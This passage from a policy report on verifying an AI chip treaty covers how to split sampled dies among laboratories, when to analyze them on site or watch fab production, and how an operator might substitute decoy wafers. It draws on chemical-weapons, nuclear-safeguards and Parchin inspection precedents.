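Each laboratory needs several dies for destructive analysis. One possible allocation of a 60-die wafer is:

| Recipient | Dies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate's laboratory | 4 | One to cut through, two to strip, one spare |
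| Host state's laboratory | 4 | The same |
| Second laboratory, in a third country | 4 | The same |
| Long-term reserve | 12 | Two sealed sets of six, stored in different countries |
| Temporary reserve | 36 | Sealed until both sides accept the result, then returned to the operator |

The long-term reserve is large enough to give all three laboratories a fresh set. Both sides should watch the sawing of the wafer and record where each die came from. Sawing destroys most of the test structures printed between the dies, so the laboratories learn less about the fab's process.

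The two sides can choose the dies without trusting each other's random numbers. Each writes a number from 1 to 60 and puts it in an envelope, and they open the envelopes together. They add the numbers and subtract 60 if the total is over 60. The result is the position of the next die, and they draw again if somebody already has that die. As long as one side picks its number at random and keeps it secret, the other cannot influence the result.

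Suppose the operator has hidden a forbidden design in six of the 60 dies, and each laboratory would recognize it in any die it received. Each laboratory would have about a 35 percent chance of getting at least one of the six. The chance that at least one of the three laboratories got one would be about 75 percent, but the chance that all three did would be only 3 percent. Honest laboratories would therefore report different results in almost three quarters of such cases.

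Majority voting would be a bad rule here, since it would often clear the operator when one laboratory had found a forbidden die and the other two had not. A better rule would treat one such finding as a reason to open the reserves. If one laboratory had found a single forbidden die and the others none, the remaining five forbidden dies would have to be among the 48 in reserve, and a quick examination of all 48 would find them. Examining only the 12 long-term reserve dies would leave about a 22 percent chance of finding none of the five. This is the main reason to keep the other 36 until both sides have accepted the result.

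### What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate. Representatives of the inspected state or facility take the samples at the inspectors' request, while the inspectors watch. Inspectors can take samples themselves only if the two sides agreed to this in advance. Analysis should happen on site where possible, and the inspected state has the right to be present.

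If inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send a sample off site, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must analyze it. The OPCW's Director-General chooses the laboratories, and they return any unused material to the OPCW. In a procedure the OPCW described in about 2014, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two for analysis on site and set five aside in case they need outside laboratories.

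These rules give the inspected state less than it would have if each side tested for itself. The state gets material to check the official result, but its own result does not count as one of the two the Convention requires. It can attach written comments to the inspection report, which the OPCW's staff prepare from the designated laboratories' findings. The Convention is therefore a stronger precedent for combining split samples with a common institution than for replacing that institution. The rules had also not been tested in a challenge inspection, the hardest case, in which one state accuses another and demands a visit. None had taken place when the OPCW described its procedure.

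The OPCW has used splitting in serious disputes, though. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and two other people were poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the OPCW collected its own samples. It split them in front of a British expert and gave the United Kingdom a share of each, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). Environmental samples went to two laboratories and biomedical samples to another two. The OPCW also took shares of samples the British authorities had already collected, to check the British analysis. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification of the poison.

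Splitting a jointly witnessed sample also makes a national laboratory's results more likely to count as evidence. In 2013, France gave a UN mission in Syria test results that showed signs of the nerve agent sarin. The United Nations (2013) accepted that the laboratory was competent, but did not treat the results as independently verified because it could not confirm the samples' chain of custody. This was so even though the mission's own samples from the same incident also showed signs of sarin. A chip that a rival government had obtained privately would have the same weakness.

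### When two laboratories disagree

The main objection to letting each side test its own share is that the host state's laboratory could report that a chip is compliant while the inspectorate's reports that it is forbidden. Other treaty members would have trouble telling who was lying, since both governments have an obvious interest in the result. A national laboratory's finding is most persuasive to outsiders when it goes against its government's interest.

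Laboratories can disagree without anyone lying. In the OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003), laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States analyzed portions of the same sample, while two more portions stayed in a secure archive as a reserve. All three laboratories found the same banned or controlled chemical, but one laboratory concentrated its sample and found another such chemical. The OPCW had set a minimum concentration for reporting, so it could judge whether such a difference mattered.

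The UN mission in Syria faced a larger disagreement. A Turkish pathologist took samples from 12 organs and tissues of a woman who had died after an alleged sarin attack. The mission took three sets and Turkish officials kept a fourth. Two laboratories found signs of sarin in eight of the samples, but only one did in the other four. The United Nations decided that the overall pattern was positive and did not use a third laboratory. Turkey also tested the woman's blood in one of its own laboratories, but the methods there were not adequate for detecting chemical weapons. A state without a capable laboratory would get little from its share, and few states can reconstruct an advanced chip.

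Having two laboratories can even reduce errors. The Bochum researchers' software wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small logic circuits from which designers build a chip. If two laboratories each made 500 such errors at random among 1.5 million cells, they would wrongly flag the same cell only about once in every six comparisons of their full results, so cells that both flag would deserve attention first. But some errors are not random, and two honest laboratories could both miss the same alteration. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* found that some cells with different functions look the same in microscope images.

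Dishonest disagreements need a referee, whose job should be much smaller than the original analysis. A laboratory that reports a forbidden circuit can be required to give the circuit's exact position and layer. The referee can then strip a reserve die down to that layer and photograph a small area, with both sides present, instead of reconstructing the whole chip. The two sides should choose the referee before the first inspection, because afterwards each would prefer a laboratory it expected to take its side. They could also compare methods in advance. Brazil and Argentina each have laboratories that analyze nuclear material, and their joint nuclear inspection agency, ABACC, has discussed with the IAEA how these laboratories take part in comparison exercises (ABACC 2024).

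Using a referee requires some of the trust that splitting was supposed to make unnecessary. The two sides would need to trust it only occasionally and on a narrow question, but a determined government could still reject its answer. In the Salisbury case, Russia's foreign minister claimed that a laboratory had found a different nerve agent. The OPCW replied that the chemical came from a control sample it had made to test the laboratories. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia still contested this explanation.

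Splitting would have some value even if the referee failed. The inspecting government would know what its own laboratory had found and could respond by demanding more inspections or leaving the treaty. In an agreement between two powers, this may be enough to deter cheating, because each mainly needs to convince itself. Splitting without a working referee would be much less useful in a treaty that relied on many other states to punish violations, because those states would have only the two conflicting reports to go on.

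The risk of exposing the chip's design may be a bigger obstacle than disagreement. Three laboratories could copy the circuit instead of one, and one of them would belong to a rival state. The problem would be smaller for guarantee processors if they used open-source designs or jointly designed components, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. But leading AI chips are proprietary. A rival can buy some of them and take them apart after they go on sale, but a sample from the fab could expose a design months earlier.

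Some companies that the OPCW inspects protect their trade secrets by insisting on a restricted mode of analysis, which can prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. Chip laboratories could similarly use software that reports only mismatches with the declared design and deletes the images. But the chip's designer could not enforce that restriction in a rival government's laboratory, because the rival would control the microscope, the software and the storage.

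## The case for analyzing chips on site, or watching production instead

A chip designer would have less to fear from a rival's laboratory if the dies never left the host state. Inspectors could examine the dies under their own microscopes at the fab and take home only the result. Some proposals rely less on samples and would have inspectors watch production, so they would not have to infer what the fab makes from a few dies.

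### Moving the inspector or moving the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early discussion of where to inspect chips already in data centers to check whether their owner used them for a forbidden training run. The inspectorate could send someone to the data center, which may be cheaper if it wants to see several chips there, or the owner could send the chips to a neutral inspection site. Shavit thinks security-conscious owners may prefer the neutral site because it keeps inspectors out of the building. Owners could also remove storage drives before shipping a server, so that much of the sensitive data stays behind.

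That reasoning does not carry over well to a fab, because nobody can remove the circuit from a die before shipping it. Analysis at a neutral site would protect the fab's manufacturing methods but expose the chip's design. Analysis at the fab would keep the design in a locked room but bring foreign inspectors onto the site. The fab's operator may therefore prefer the neutral site, while the company that designed the chip may prefer analysis at the fab.

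Shavit's inspections are also much quicker than taking a chip apart, because the inspector only matches the serial number, reads the chip's activity logs and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially at a central location. Analysts who strip and photograph every layer would check far fewer, so this estimate is a poor guide to staffing a laboratory at a fab.

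### The laboratories at reprocessing plants

Nuclear inspectors faced the same choice at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. Euratom, the European nuclear community, inspects civil nuclear material in the EU. It used to send most of its samples from Sellafield, in England, to a laboratory in Karlsruhe, Germany, according to CORDIS's *Breakthrough for nuclear safeguards as on-site laboratory is inaugurated in Sellafield*. Euratom opened laboratories at Sellafield in 1999 and at La Hague, in France, in 2000. Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues (2010) explain in *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants* that sending samples to a central laboratory would have been too slow and expensive for plants that separate several tonnes of fissile material a year.

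The Sellafield laboratory cost £5.1 million to set up and could analyze up to 1,000 samples a year, with results within 48 hours, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Euratom opens UK laboratory*. At full capacity for ten years, the capital cost would be about £510 a sample, excluding wages. Areva's *Inauguration of the Analytical On-Site Laboratory at La Hague* (2000) put the La Hague laboratory's capacity at more than 1,500 samples a year. Both announcements predicted lower costs and fewer shipments, but neither estimated the transport savings.

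The analysts work for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, not for the plant. Two or three of them travel from Karlsruhe to La Hague each week, about 45 weeks a year, according to the Centre. They have analyzed around 15,000 samples in just over two decades, or roughly 700 a year.

Japan's plant at Rokkasho has an on-site laboratory that the IAEA and Japan have operated jointly since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. A forum of more than 50 experts from five countries had recommended an on-site laboratory, again to save time and shipping costs, according to Johnson and Ehinger (2010) in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*. *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* describes how staff of the Nuclear Material Control Center, a Japanese safeguards organization, measure samples with IAEA staff. The center's *Human and Financial Resources* lists 40 chemical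 analysts in two laboratories and an annual budget of $30 million for the whole organization. Rokkasho is probably the best model for a chip laboratory that the host state and the inspectorate would run together.

Most of the economic case for on-site analysis does not apply to chips, because an ordinary courier can carry them. But cost may not be the main obstacle to on-site analysis either. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen fabs in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, and a few million dollars of equipment at each would be little compared with the price of an advanced fab.

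The better argument for working on site is that the sample spends less time out of the inspectors' sight. Casteleyn and colleagues list sample authentication and the chance to repeat a measurement among the main advantages. If a die from one wafer looked suspicious, inspectors at the fab could ask for another wafer from the same lot before it left the building. Inspectors who waited for results from a foreign laboratory might find that the operator had already shipped or scrapped the rest of the lot.

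### Which instruments could stand at a fab

Euratom's analysts measure most samples with fast X-ray and gamma-ray methods. They use mass spectrometry, which takes more labor, on about 10 percent, partly to check the fast methods. A chip laboratory could divide its work similarly.

| Instrument | What it could show | Who could control it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical wafer scanner | Whether the visible layout matches a reference wafer | The operator, with inspectors testing it on wafers of known content |
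| Electrical tester | Whether a finished die performs as declared | The inspectorate, using its own test program |
| Magnetic-field sensor | Large added circuits in a working chip | The inspectorate |
| Electron microscope, with tools for stripping layers | The circuit itself | The inspectorate, in a room that both sides lock |

The first three need not damage the chip, so the operator could get its processors back. Only the microscope could settle a dispute about a small alteration.

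Johnson and Ehinger say that inspectors should preferably have independent equipment, but that a lack of space or money sometimes forces them to use the operator's. They then have to authenticate it, or make sure that its readings are genuine. An optical scanner on a production line would probably belong to the operator and need authentication, since few operators would let an outsider run one. A microscope in a separate room is easier for the inspectorate to own.

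The host state would still worry that the inspectorate's microscope was secretly copying the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides vet devices that monitor traffic between AI chips, one to make sure they work and the other to make sure they do nothing else. Both sides could vet microscopes in the same way. The 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices from AI training sites. A laboratory at a fab could apply that rule to its images.

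#### How an operator could interfere

The main drawback of this approach is that the evidence stays at the operator's site. The La Hague laboratory is inside one of the plant's buildings, its procedures follow the plant's site rules, and the plant's pneumatic tubes deliver its samples. The analysts are away for about seven weeks a year. At a fab with a similar arrangement, a dishonest operator could use such an absence to alter the microscope's computer or swap a stored die.

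Cruder interference might also work. Electron microscopes are sensitive to vibration and stray magnetic fields, so an operator could use either to spoil the images and blame nearby machinery. This could give the operator time to prepare a decoy, though it would not make a forbidden die look compliant.

One partial remedy is to give each sample a one-in-ten chance of being sent to a foreign laboratory, selecting at random only after the on-site laboratory has recorded its result. If an operator had falsified 20 results, the chance that at least one of those samples would be sent abroad is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. This still exposes some designs to the foreign laboratory, but far fewer than sending every sample would.

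An inspectorate that relies on a single laboratory at the plant also needs a back-up plan in case that laboratory becomes unavailable. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai (2023), in *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, say that shipping Rokkasho's samples elsewhere would be impractical because there are so many. The operator therefore agreed to work with the IAEA and the Japanese authorities on using the operator's own laboratory as the back-up, although this makes the samples and procedures harder to authenticate. Chips are easier to ship, so a chip inspectorate could send its samples to a laboratory elsewhere instead.

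The host state can also withdraw its consent. When the United Kingdom left Euratom, the European safeguards arrangements there were due to end on 31 December 2020, according to the British nuclear regulator's *UK SSAC and safeguards post Brexit* (ONR, 2020). A later factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2022) mentions only the laboratory at La Hague. Little depended on the Sellafield laboratory by then, because reprocessing there was ending anyway. A state that left a chip treaty during a dispute could do more harm, because it might keep the instruments, the images and the reserve dies.

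A jointly guarded building just outside the fab's fence may be the best compromise. The operator would not control its doors or power, inspectors would not need to enter the fab to use it, and the chip design would stay in the host state.

### Watching the production line

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions manufacturing oversight only briefly. To confirm that hardware matches its design, it suggests taking apart and scanning a random sample, "and/or oversight of manufacturing". It calls both technically challenging and leaves open whether one could replace the other. Aarne and Petrie would similarly have an international body oversee production of their security processors, in addition to testing them.

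Other proposals describe the overseers' work in more detail. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* outlines a hypothetical system with monitors at the fab's exits, instruments on the production line, and accounts of both chips and chip-making machines. Scher and Thiergart include cameras, interviews with employees and inventory audits. They rate continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible in less than a year. It seems realistic to hire inspectors and install cameras in that time, but optimistic to expect a leading fab to agree to admit them.

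The best argument for watching production is that it covers wafers the operator never declared, which a random draw from the declared list cannot include. A counter at the exit or on a machine would record those wafers too. This coverage matters most for a treaty that caps production.

The 2025 draft treaty bases its controls on this kind of monitoring. It would track new AI chips until they are installed in a declared data center. If monitoring at a plant is not feasible or not in place, the plant must stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body accepts the arrangements. An operator who kept inspectors out would therefore lose production, which is a much stronger incentive to cooperate than the prospect of a critical report.

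The draft also treats broken and defective AI chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. If this rule covered dies that fail testing at the fab, an operator would find it much harder to pass off good wafers as scrap.

Monitoring would extend to high-bandwidth memory, which two or three companies dominate. Memory counts could provide a check on the fab's figures. If each processor needs eight stacks of memory and 80,000 stacks are missing, somebody may have enough for 10,000 undeclared processors. The check would not be exact, since some stacks fail and an operator could store bare dies until it found memory for them.

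### What the missile plants show

The draft treaty cites a precedent, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. The INF Treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at designated plants that had made those missiles. Inspectors could monitor the perimeter and exits continuously, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it. They could not enter the plant. A fab's operator might accept this arrangement, since inspectors at the gate would learn little about how the fab makes chips.

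A wafer is much easier to hide than a missile, though. Each wafer weighs about 128 grams, so a full production lot weighs a little over 3 kilograms and would fit in a backpack. That lot would hold about 1,500 large AI processors. Monitors at a fab would have to check people, bags and waste as well as trucks. Weighing boxes would still help them count wafers, because one extra wafer would make a box noticeably heavier.

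Inspectors could not distinguish a permitted design from a forbidden one by weighing or X-raying closed boxes. The draft's commentary says that current AI chips are easy to distinguish from other chips, partly by their large memory and partly by their circuits for multiplying matrices. But the packaging plant adds the memory after the wafer leaves the fab. Until then the wafer has only the circuits, and someone has to image them to identify them.

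Inspectors could learn more by watching the masks. A fab needs a set of masks for each design, so inspectors could register every mask and record which ones go into the scanners. The operator would have to use an unregistered mask or register one with a false description to print a forbidden design. Monitoring the scanners should catch an unregistered mask, but inspectors would have to examine the mask or a die printed from it to catch a false description.

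#### What constant watching gives away

A few dies reveal one company's design and some results of the fab's process, while permanent monitors inside the fab could reveal the process itself. Even a simple record of masks and wafers would show how much each customer orders, and records from other machines could reveal the order of the steps and how many wafers fail. A competitor could use this information for years. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warns that inspecting chip-making machines directly could be harder and more disruptive than inspecting chips, and could raise stronger concerns about secrecy.

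The draft treaty notes that two government inspectors are permanently based at each American commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for the American government, and a fab's operator would worry much more about inspectors from a rival state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says a third party may be easier to trust not to steal information, although it could take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence services.

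Sensors could record less than a human observer would see. A device on a scanner might store only the mask's identity and the number of wafers, and report only whether they match the declaration. The same paper suggests that AI systems could carry out some checks, because inspectors could wipe the systems' memory afterwards. When the paper appeared in 2025, it was unclear when AI agents would be capable enough. They are far more capable at the end of 2026, so reliability is probably the bigger problem. Both sides would still have to trust the software and the data it received.

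Existing fabs also have no space or wiring set aside for any of this. Johnson and Ehinger report that early safeguards added to Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai were unusable or inadequate. The draft treaty's commentary estimates that only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. That limits the number of plants to equip, but interrupting production at any of them would be very expensive.

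Inspectors would not need to watch everything equally closely. At Rokkasho, the IAEA identified just under 100 tanks that mattered for safeguards. Inspectors observed three calibration runs for the most important tanks and at least one for the next group, and used the operator's data for the rest. At a fab, the exits, the mask store and the scanners would deserve the most attention.

### Whether watching can replace sampling

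Watching production can replace many samples, but probably not all of them. Suppose a fab makes 5,000 wafers of one declared design in a quarter. Without monitoring, inspectors would need to test 59 randomly chosen wafers to reliably detect a forbidden design on 5 percent of the 5,000. If they knew from monitoring that every wafer was made with the same set of masks, one wafer could in principle show what all 5,000 contain.

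Taking only one sample would be risky because the monitoring might fail. If the operator secretly used another set of masks for 250 of the wafers, a single random sample would have a 5 percent chance of including one of them. With 14 samples, the chance would be about 51 percent. A moderate number of random samples is therefore still worth taking as a check on the monitoring.

The value of laboratory analysis also depends on what the treaty requires. Under a production cap, samples mainly confirm which wafers count towards the cap. Laboratory analysis matters more if the treaty requires a safety circuit on every chip, because inspectors could watch a fab print the approved masks perfectly and still miss a flaw that someone hid in the design.

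Monitoring also helps sampling if it is in place before inspectors choose a wafer, because cameras and machine records could help show where the wafer came from. Shavit would extend the monitoring beyond the fab, with secure transport for wafers and dies as they go through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible.

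## Can inspectors tell that a sample came from the declared production run?

Seals and second laboratories cannot help if the operator hands over a decoy, because both are used only after the handover. Inspectors therefore have to prevent or detect the substitution while the wafer is still in the operator's building, and probably while the operator's robots are carrying it.

### How an operator could arrange an exchange

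An operator could prepare decoys before the inspectors arrive. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 wafers that a fab declares in a quarter carry a forbidden design. The operator could make 250 extra permitted wafers, engrave them with the forbidden wafers' numbers, and store them where inspectors expect to find those numbers. Inspectors would then find a permitted wafer for every number they drew.

This plan is slow and leaves traces. The fab would have to start 5,250 wafers while declaring 5,000, so inspectors who counted blank wafers on delivery might notice the difference. Some of the staff who planned and ran the extra lots would also know about them. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs may be enough to expose a covert chip supply chain, but a scheme inside one fab would involve fewer people.

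An operator who can swap wafers after the inspectors choose their sample needs far fewer decoys. If inspectors draw 60 of the 5,000 wafers, they will pick about three forbidden ones on average, so ten spare permitted wafers would almost always be enough. Staff would only need time to engrave the chosen wafers' numbers on the spares. Fabs normally engrave a wafer before they process it, so a number added at the end might look different under a microscope, but inspectors would have to check for this.

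False identity marks can mislead inspectors about any sample they recognize by its number. After the alleged Super Micro scheme, in which replica servers carried copied serial-number stickers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors examine labels for tampering, test whether equipment works, and check the credentials of the company's representatives against a list sent in advance. A decoy wafer would pass the test of whether it works, because it would be a real wafer with working chips.

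#### Wafers that leave the inspected area

The operator could also move forbidden wafers somewhere the inspectors have no right to go. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, reported that an automated overhead track that could carry wafers connected two fabs belonging to SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker. American export rules treated the two buildings as separate, but the article argues that they were effectively a single fab for production purposes. One made advanced chips and was on a US list that restricts what companies can sell to it. The other could import more equipment because SMIC claimed it ran only older processes.

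Patel and colleagues, writing about export controls, infer from the track that the buildings share equipment, but they do not document what traveled along it. The track still illustrates a problem for a treaty. If inspectors had access to only one of two connected buildings, the operator could send forbidden lots to the other by track when inspectors arrived. A monitor at the front gate would not record the transfer, because the wafers would never pass through the gate.

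The inspected area should therefore include every building that a wafer can reach without passing one of the inspectorate's own counters. Company names and street addresses are a poor guide to its boundary. The same article describes a newer company building a cleanroom across the street from a restricted chipmaker, and one person could carry a full lot across a street.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, by Mauricio Baker, includes two measures that would help. Inspectors would compare a fab's layout with its declared design to look for secret rooms. At data centers, they would watch the exits of rooms they had not yet searched, so that staff could not move chips out before the search. Inspectors could do the same at a fab if they also watched the openings that the robots use.

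#### The gap between choosing and receiving

Baker's scheme has a weakness at the next step, where the operator provides access to the chips that inspectors have selected by number. The operator could present different chips marked with those numbers. If the chips are in a server bolted into a rack, inspectors can reduce this risk by walking to the rack themselves. In a fab, a robot fetches the wafer's container, and it could just as easily fetch a different one.

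### What exchanges do to the odds

Suppose a share f of a fab's dies is forbidden, and inspectors take n dies at random, each from a different wafer. Let s be the probability that the operator exchanges a forbidden die without anybody noticing. One draw exposes the violation only if the die is forbidden and the operator does not get away with an exchange, which has a probability of f(1 − s). The chance that at least one of the n draws exposes the violation is therefore:

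1 − (1 − f(1 − s))^n

This counts a noticed exchange as a detection, and it assumes that the laboratory recognizes every forbidden die it receives. The table gives the results when 5 percent of the dies are forbidden.

| Probability that a forbidden die is exchanged unnoticed (s) | Chance of detection with 60 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 119 |
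| 0.8 | 45% | 299 |
| 0.9 | 26% | 598 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 5,990 |
| 1 | 0% | No number is enough |

The 45 percent in the third row is also the chance of detection if the operator exchanges every forbidden die and the inspectors catch one exchange in five. If they catch none, s is 1 and the chance of detection is zero even if they take every die in the store, because they will end up with only permitted dies.

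Taking more samples helps when exchanges sometimes fail, but inspectors need many more to improve detection substantially. At s = 0.9, they could raise the chance of detection from 26 to 45 percent by doubling their samples to 120. They could get the same improvement with the original 60 samples by catching or preventing one more exchange in every ten, which would reduce s to 0.8.

The formula is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each exchange succeeds or fails independently. A method that fools the inspectors once is likely to fool them every time. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the operator has a method that always works, and a 10 percent chance that it has no working method and exchanges nothing. The average value of s is still 0.9, but the chance of detection with 60 samples is now under 10 percent instead of 26 percent, and taking more samples cannot raise it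 above 10 percent.

Using several different checks is therefore better than repeating one. If the operator exchanges every forbidden die and three independent checks each catch one exchange in five, together they catch about 49 percent of exchanges. With 60 samples, the chance of detection rises from 45 percent with one check to 77 percent with all three. To reach 90 percent, the inspectors would have to catch about three exchanges in four. These gains depend on the checks being independent. Three cameras that send their pictures through one computer are closer to a single check, since an operator who controls the computer controls all three.

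### Choosing late and stopping the wafers

The simplest countermeasure is to give the operator little time to exchange a wafer. The operator would first file a complete list of its wafers and their locations, so that it could not change the list to suit the draw. The inspectors would then draw a number and expect that wafer within minutes. This would make an improvised exchange much harder, and a cheating operator would have to prepare 250 decoys in advance instead of keeping ten spares.

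According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, states that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol admit inspectors to declared facilities at two hours' notice for some inspections, down from 24 hours. Two hours would still be long enough for robots in a fab to rearrange a store of wafers before inspectors arrive. The time between drawing a sample and handing it over matters more than the notice given for the visit.

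An operator might also say that it had already shipped the chosen wafer. To address this problem at data centers and storage sites, Baker proposes a minimum holding period, during which the owner must keep chips available for inspection before sending them on. At a fab that makes 5,000 wafers a quarter, a two-week holding period would keep about 770 finished wafers, containing roughly 46,000 large processors, in the store at any time. Customers would therefore object to the delay.

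Inspectors could go further and freeze wafer movement during the draw in the store of finished wafers, the packing area and any track to another building. They could then check where each container was before anybody knew which one would be drawn. Freezing the whole production line would be a bad idea. It would be much more disruptive, because some steps have to follow one another within a limited time and a long pause could ruin wafers.

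Neither speed nor a freeze would defeat decoys already in the store. Inspectors could make those decoys harder to prepare by sometimes choosing unfinished wafers, because an operator would then need decoys at the same stage of production as each forbidden lot. A half-finished wafer already has its transistors, which would often be enough to show that it carries a different design, but it might not reveal a small change to the upper wiring.

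Inspectors could also insist on picking up the sample themselves. An inspector in a cleanroom suit can stand where the store releases its containers, read the wafer's number through a window or with a scanner, and take the container directly. The operator's staff then don't handle the container over the last few meters, but the inspector still has to trust the machine that delivered it.

### Rokkasho and the problem of a machine that takes the sample

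Inspectors at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan also depend on the operator's automatic system to deliver samples to the on-site laboratory, because the plant's solutions are too radioactive to draw by hand. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how the IAEA added an authentication system to this equipment.

The process starts with an empty plastic vial inside a small transport case. An inspectors' feeding machine holds the cases, and the operator orders each one to be sent out on the inspectors' schedule. Air pressure carries the case through a network of aluminum pipes at 20 meters a second to one of 23 sampling benches, each of which can draw from up to 24 vessels. A needle pierces the vial's cap, and the vacuum inside the vial draws in solution from the chosen vessel. The case then travels to the on-site laboratory.

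The operator has light sensors in the pipes to check that cases take the right route. The inspectorates have their own sensors at strategic points, which track each empty case to the bench and each full one back. These sensors record how long each trip takes and distinguish cases going to the operator's laboratory from those going to the inspectors'. The system also checks that the sampling points are still connected to the declared benches. Without this check, an operator could run a pipe from another tank and send the inspectors the wrong solution without the tracking sensors detecting it.

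A fab could copy much of this. Its containers already travel along automated tracks, and inspectors could install their own sensors to record each container's route and travel time. A trip that took twenty minutes instead of the usual four would need an explanation. But a wafer exists for weeks or months before sampling, and machines open its container many times during that period, whereas the vial of solution at Rokkasho does not exist as a sample until the needle draws it. Track sensors could miss an exchange inside the container, so inspectors would also need to read the wafer's number wherever a machine opened the container.

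#### What the system could not do

Ehinger and Johnson consider the Rokkasho sampling system far better than anything before it, but seriously limited. It can sample only a few vessels at once, and sampling takes a lot of advance planning. They call this a "definite handicap" for random sampling at short notice. When the plant declared its monthly inventory, the IAEA could not take enough random samples to verify it statistically, so inspectors started to verify about every ten days, with fewer samples each time.

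The automation that helps inspectors track a sample can also give the operator a schedule of which samples to expect. This is a problem because the same report recommends random samples at short notice to authenticate shared equipment. At a fab, the track software should be able to release any container within minutes of the draw, but the inspectorate should test this before relying on the system.

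Most of the monitoring systems at Rokkasho were designed with little or no authentication, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. The inspectors had planned to share the operator's system for measuring waste drums, but dropped the idea because they could not justify the cost of authenticating it. At the older Tokai plant, adding an automatic sampling system that inspectors could verify would have been too intrusive and expensive, and the same could be true at existing fabs.

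The report also warns that a state could use its knowledge of shared systems to help an operator defeat them. Japan's national inspectorate shares the authentication equipment with the IAEA, so the system protects the IAEA best if Japan and the plant are not working together. In a chip treaty between rivals, the inspectorate would have to assume that the host state and the operator might work together. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that outsiders test any shared system for weaknesses.

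An operator can change a sample without meaning to deceive anyone. At an earlier reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, the IAEA discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysis. The filter removed undissolved particles of fuel, so nobody measured the plutonium in them. Similarly, if an operator's staff sawed a wafer and threw away damaged dies before the inspectors chose their sample, the staff would be limiting which dies the laboratory could test.

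### Cameras at Parchin

In 2015, the IAEA wanted swipe samples from surfaces at Parchin, an Iranian military base where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives for nuclear weapons. Iranians took the samples, although inspectors usually do this work themselves and, according to the Arms Control Association, seal the bags of used cloths on the spot.

Iran would not allow the usual procedure, so the two sides negotiated a confidential compromise. When the Associated Press published details of a draft in August, critics claimed that Iran would be inspecting itself. The agency's director general rejected that description in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* (Amano, 2015). He said the arrangements were technically sound and did not compromise the agency's standards.

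The sampling took place in September. In *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, Amano (2015) confirmed that Iranians had swiped the surfaces, but said the agency had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples. His deputy, Tero Varjoranta, said in *UN agency* (2015), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, that the precautions included video and still cameras, GPS tracking, IAEA agreement on where to sample, and strict step-by-step procedures. He said the agency had let inspected countries take their own samples more than 40 times before.

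Olli Heinonen, who had previously held Varjoranta's job, thought those precedents were weaker than they sounded. He knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible nuclear weapons work had its own staff collect environmental samples for that investigation. Both men could be right, because most of the 40 cases may have involved much less suspicion.

#### Who was watching, and how

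Public accounts also differed about whether any inspector was present during the sampling. Murphy and Nasralla (2015) reported in *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* that Western diplomats had told Reuters that IAEA experts at Parchin would observe the Iranian technicians. Iran's atomic energy spokesman said that no IAEA experts were physically present. Heinonen wrote in the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* that it was unclear whether inspectors had followed a live video feed or received recordings afterwards.

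Live video would be much stronger evidence than a recording. An inspector watching live can ask the technician to turn the camera, wipe a different surface or hold up the bag. With a recording, the technician has time to stop, change something and film the scene again. The inspector might send the technician back for more footage, as Heinonen thought could have happened at Parchin, but each trip would give the host more time alone with the samples.

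Hibbs and Shea (2015), in *No, Iran is Not Allowed to Inspect Itself*, had defended the arrangement a month before the sampling. They had not seen its exact terms, but they expected the IAEA to prepare the kits and its inspectors to choose the places and watch closely. Each side would get its own set of samples, and a further set would stay under joint seals. This procedure would be a reasonable model for chips. However, their defense depended partly on inspectors standing nearby, a point Iran's spokesman later contradicted.

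#### What the samples showed

The results give some reason to think that the Iranians did not swap the cloths. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reported that the samples showed no explosive compounds or ingredients that would support this account. An operator free to fake the samples would have had good reason to add some. The analysts also found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically altered by people, which the agency considered too few to indicate any use of nuclear material there.

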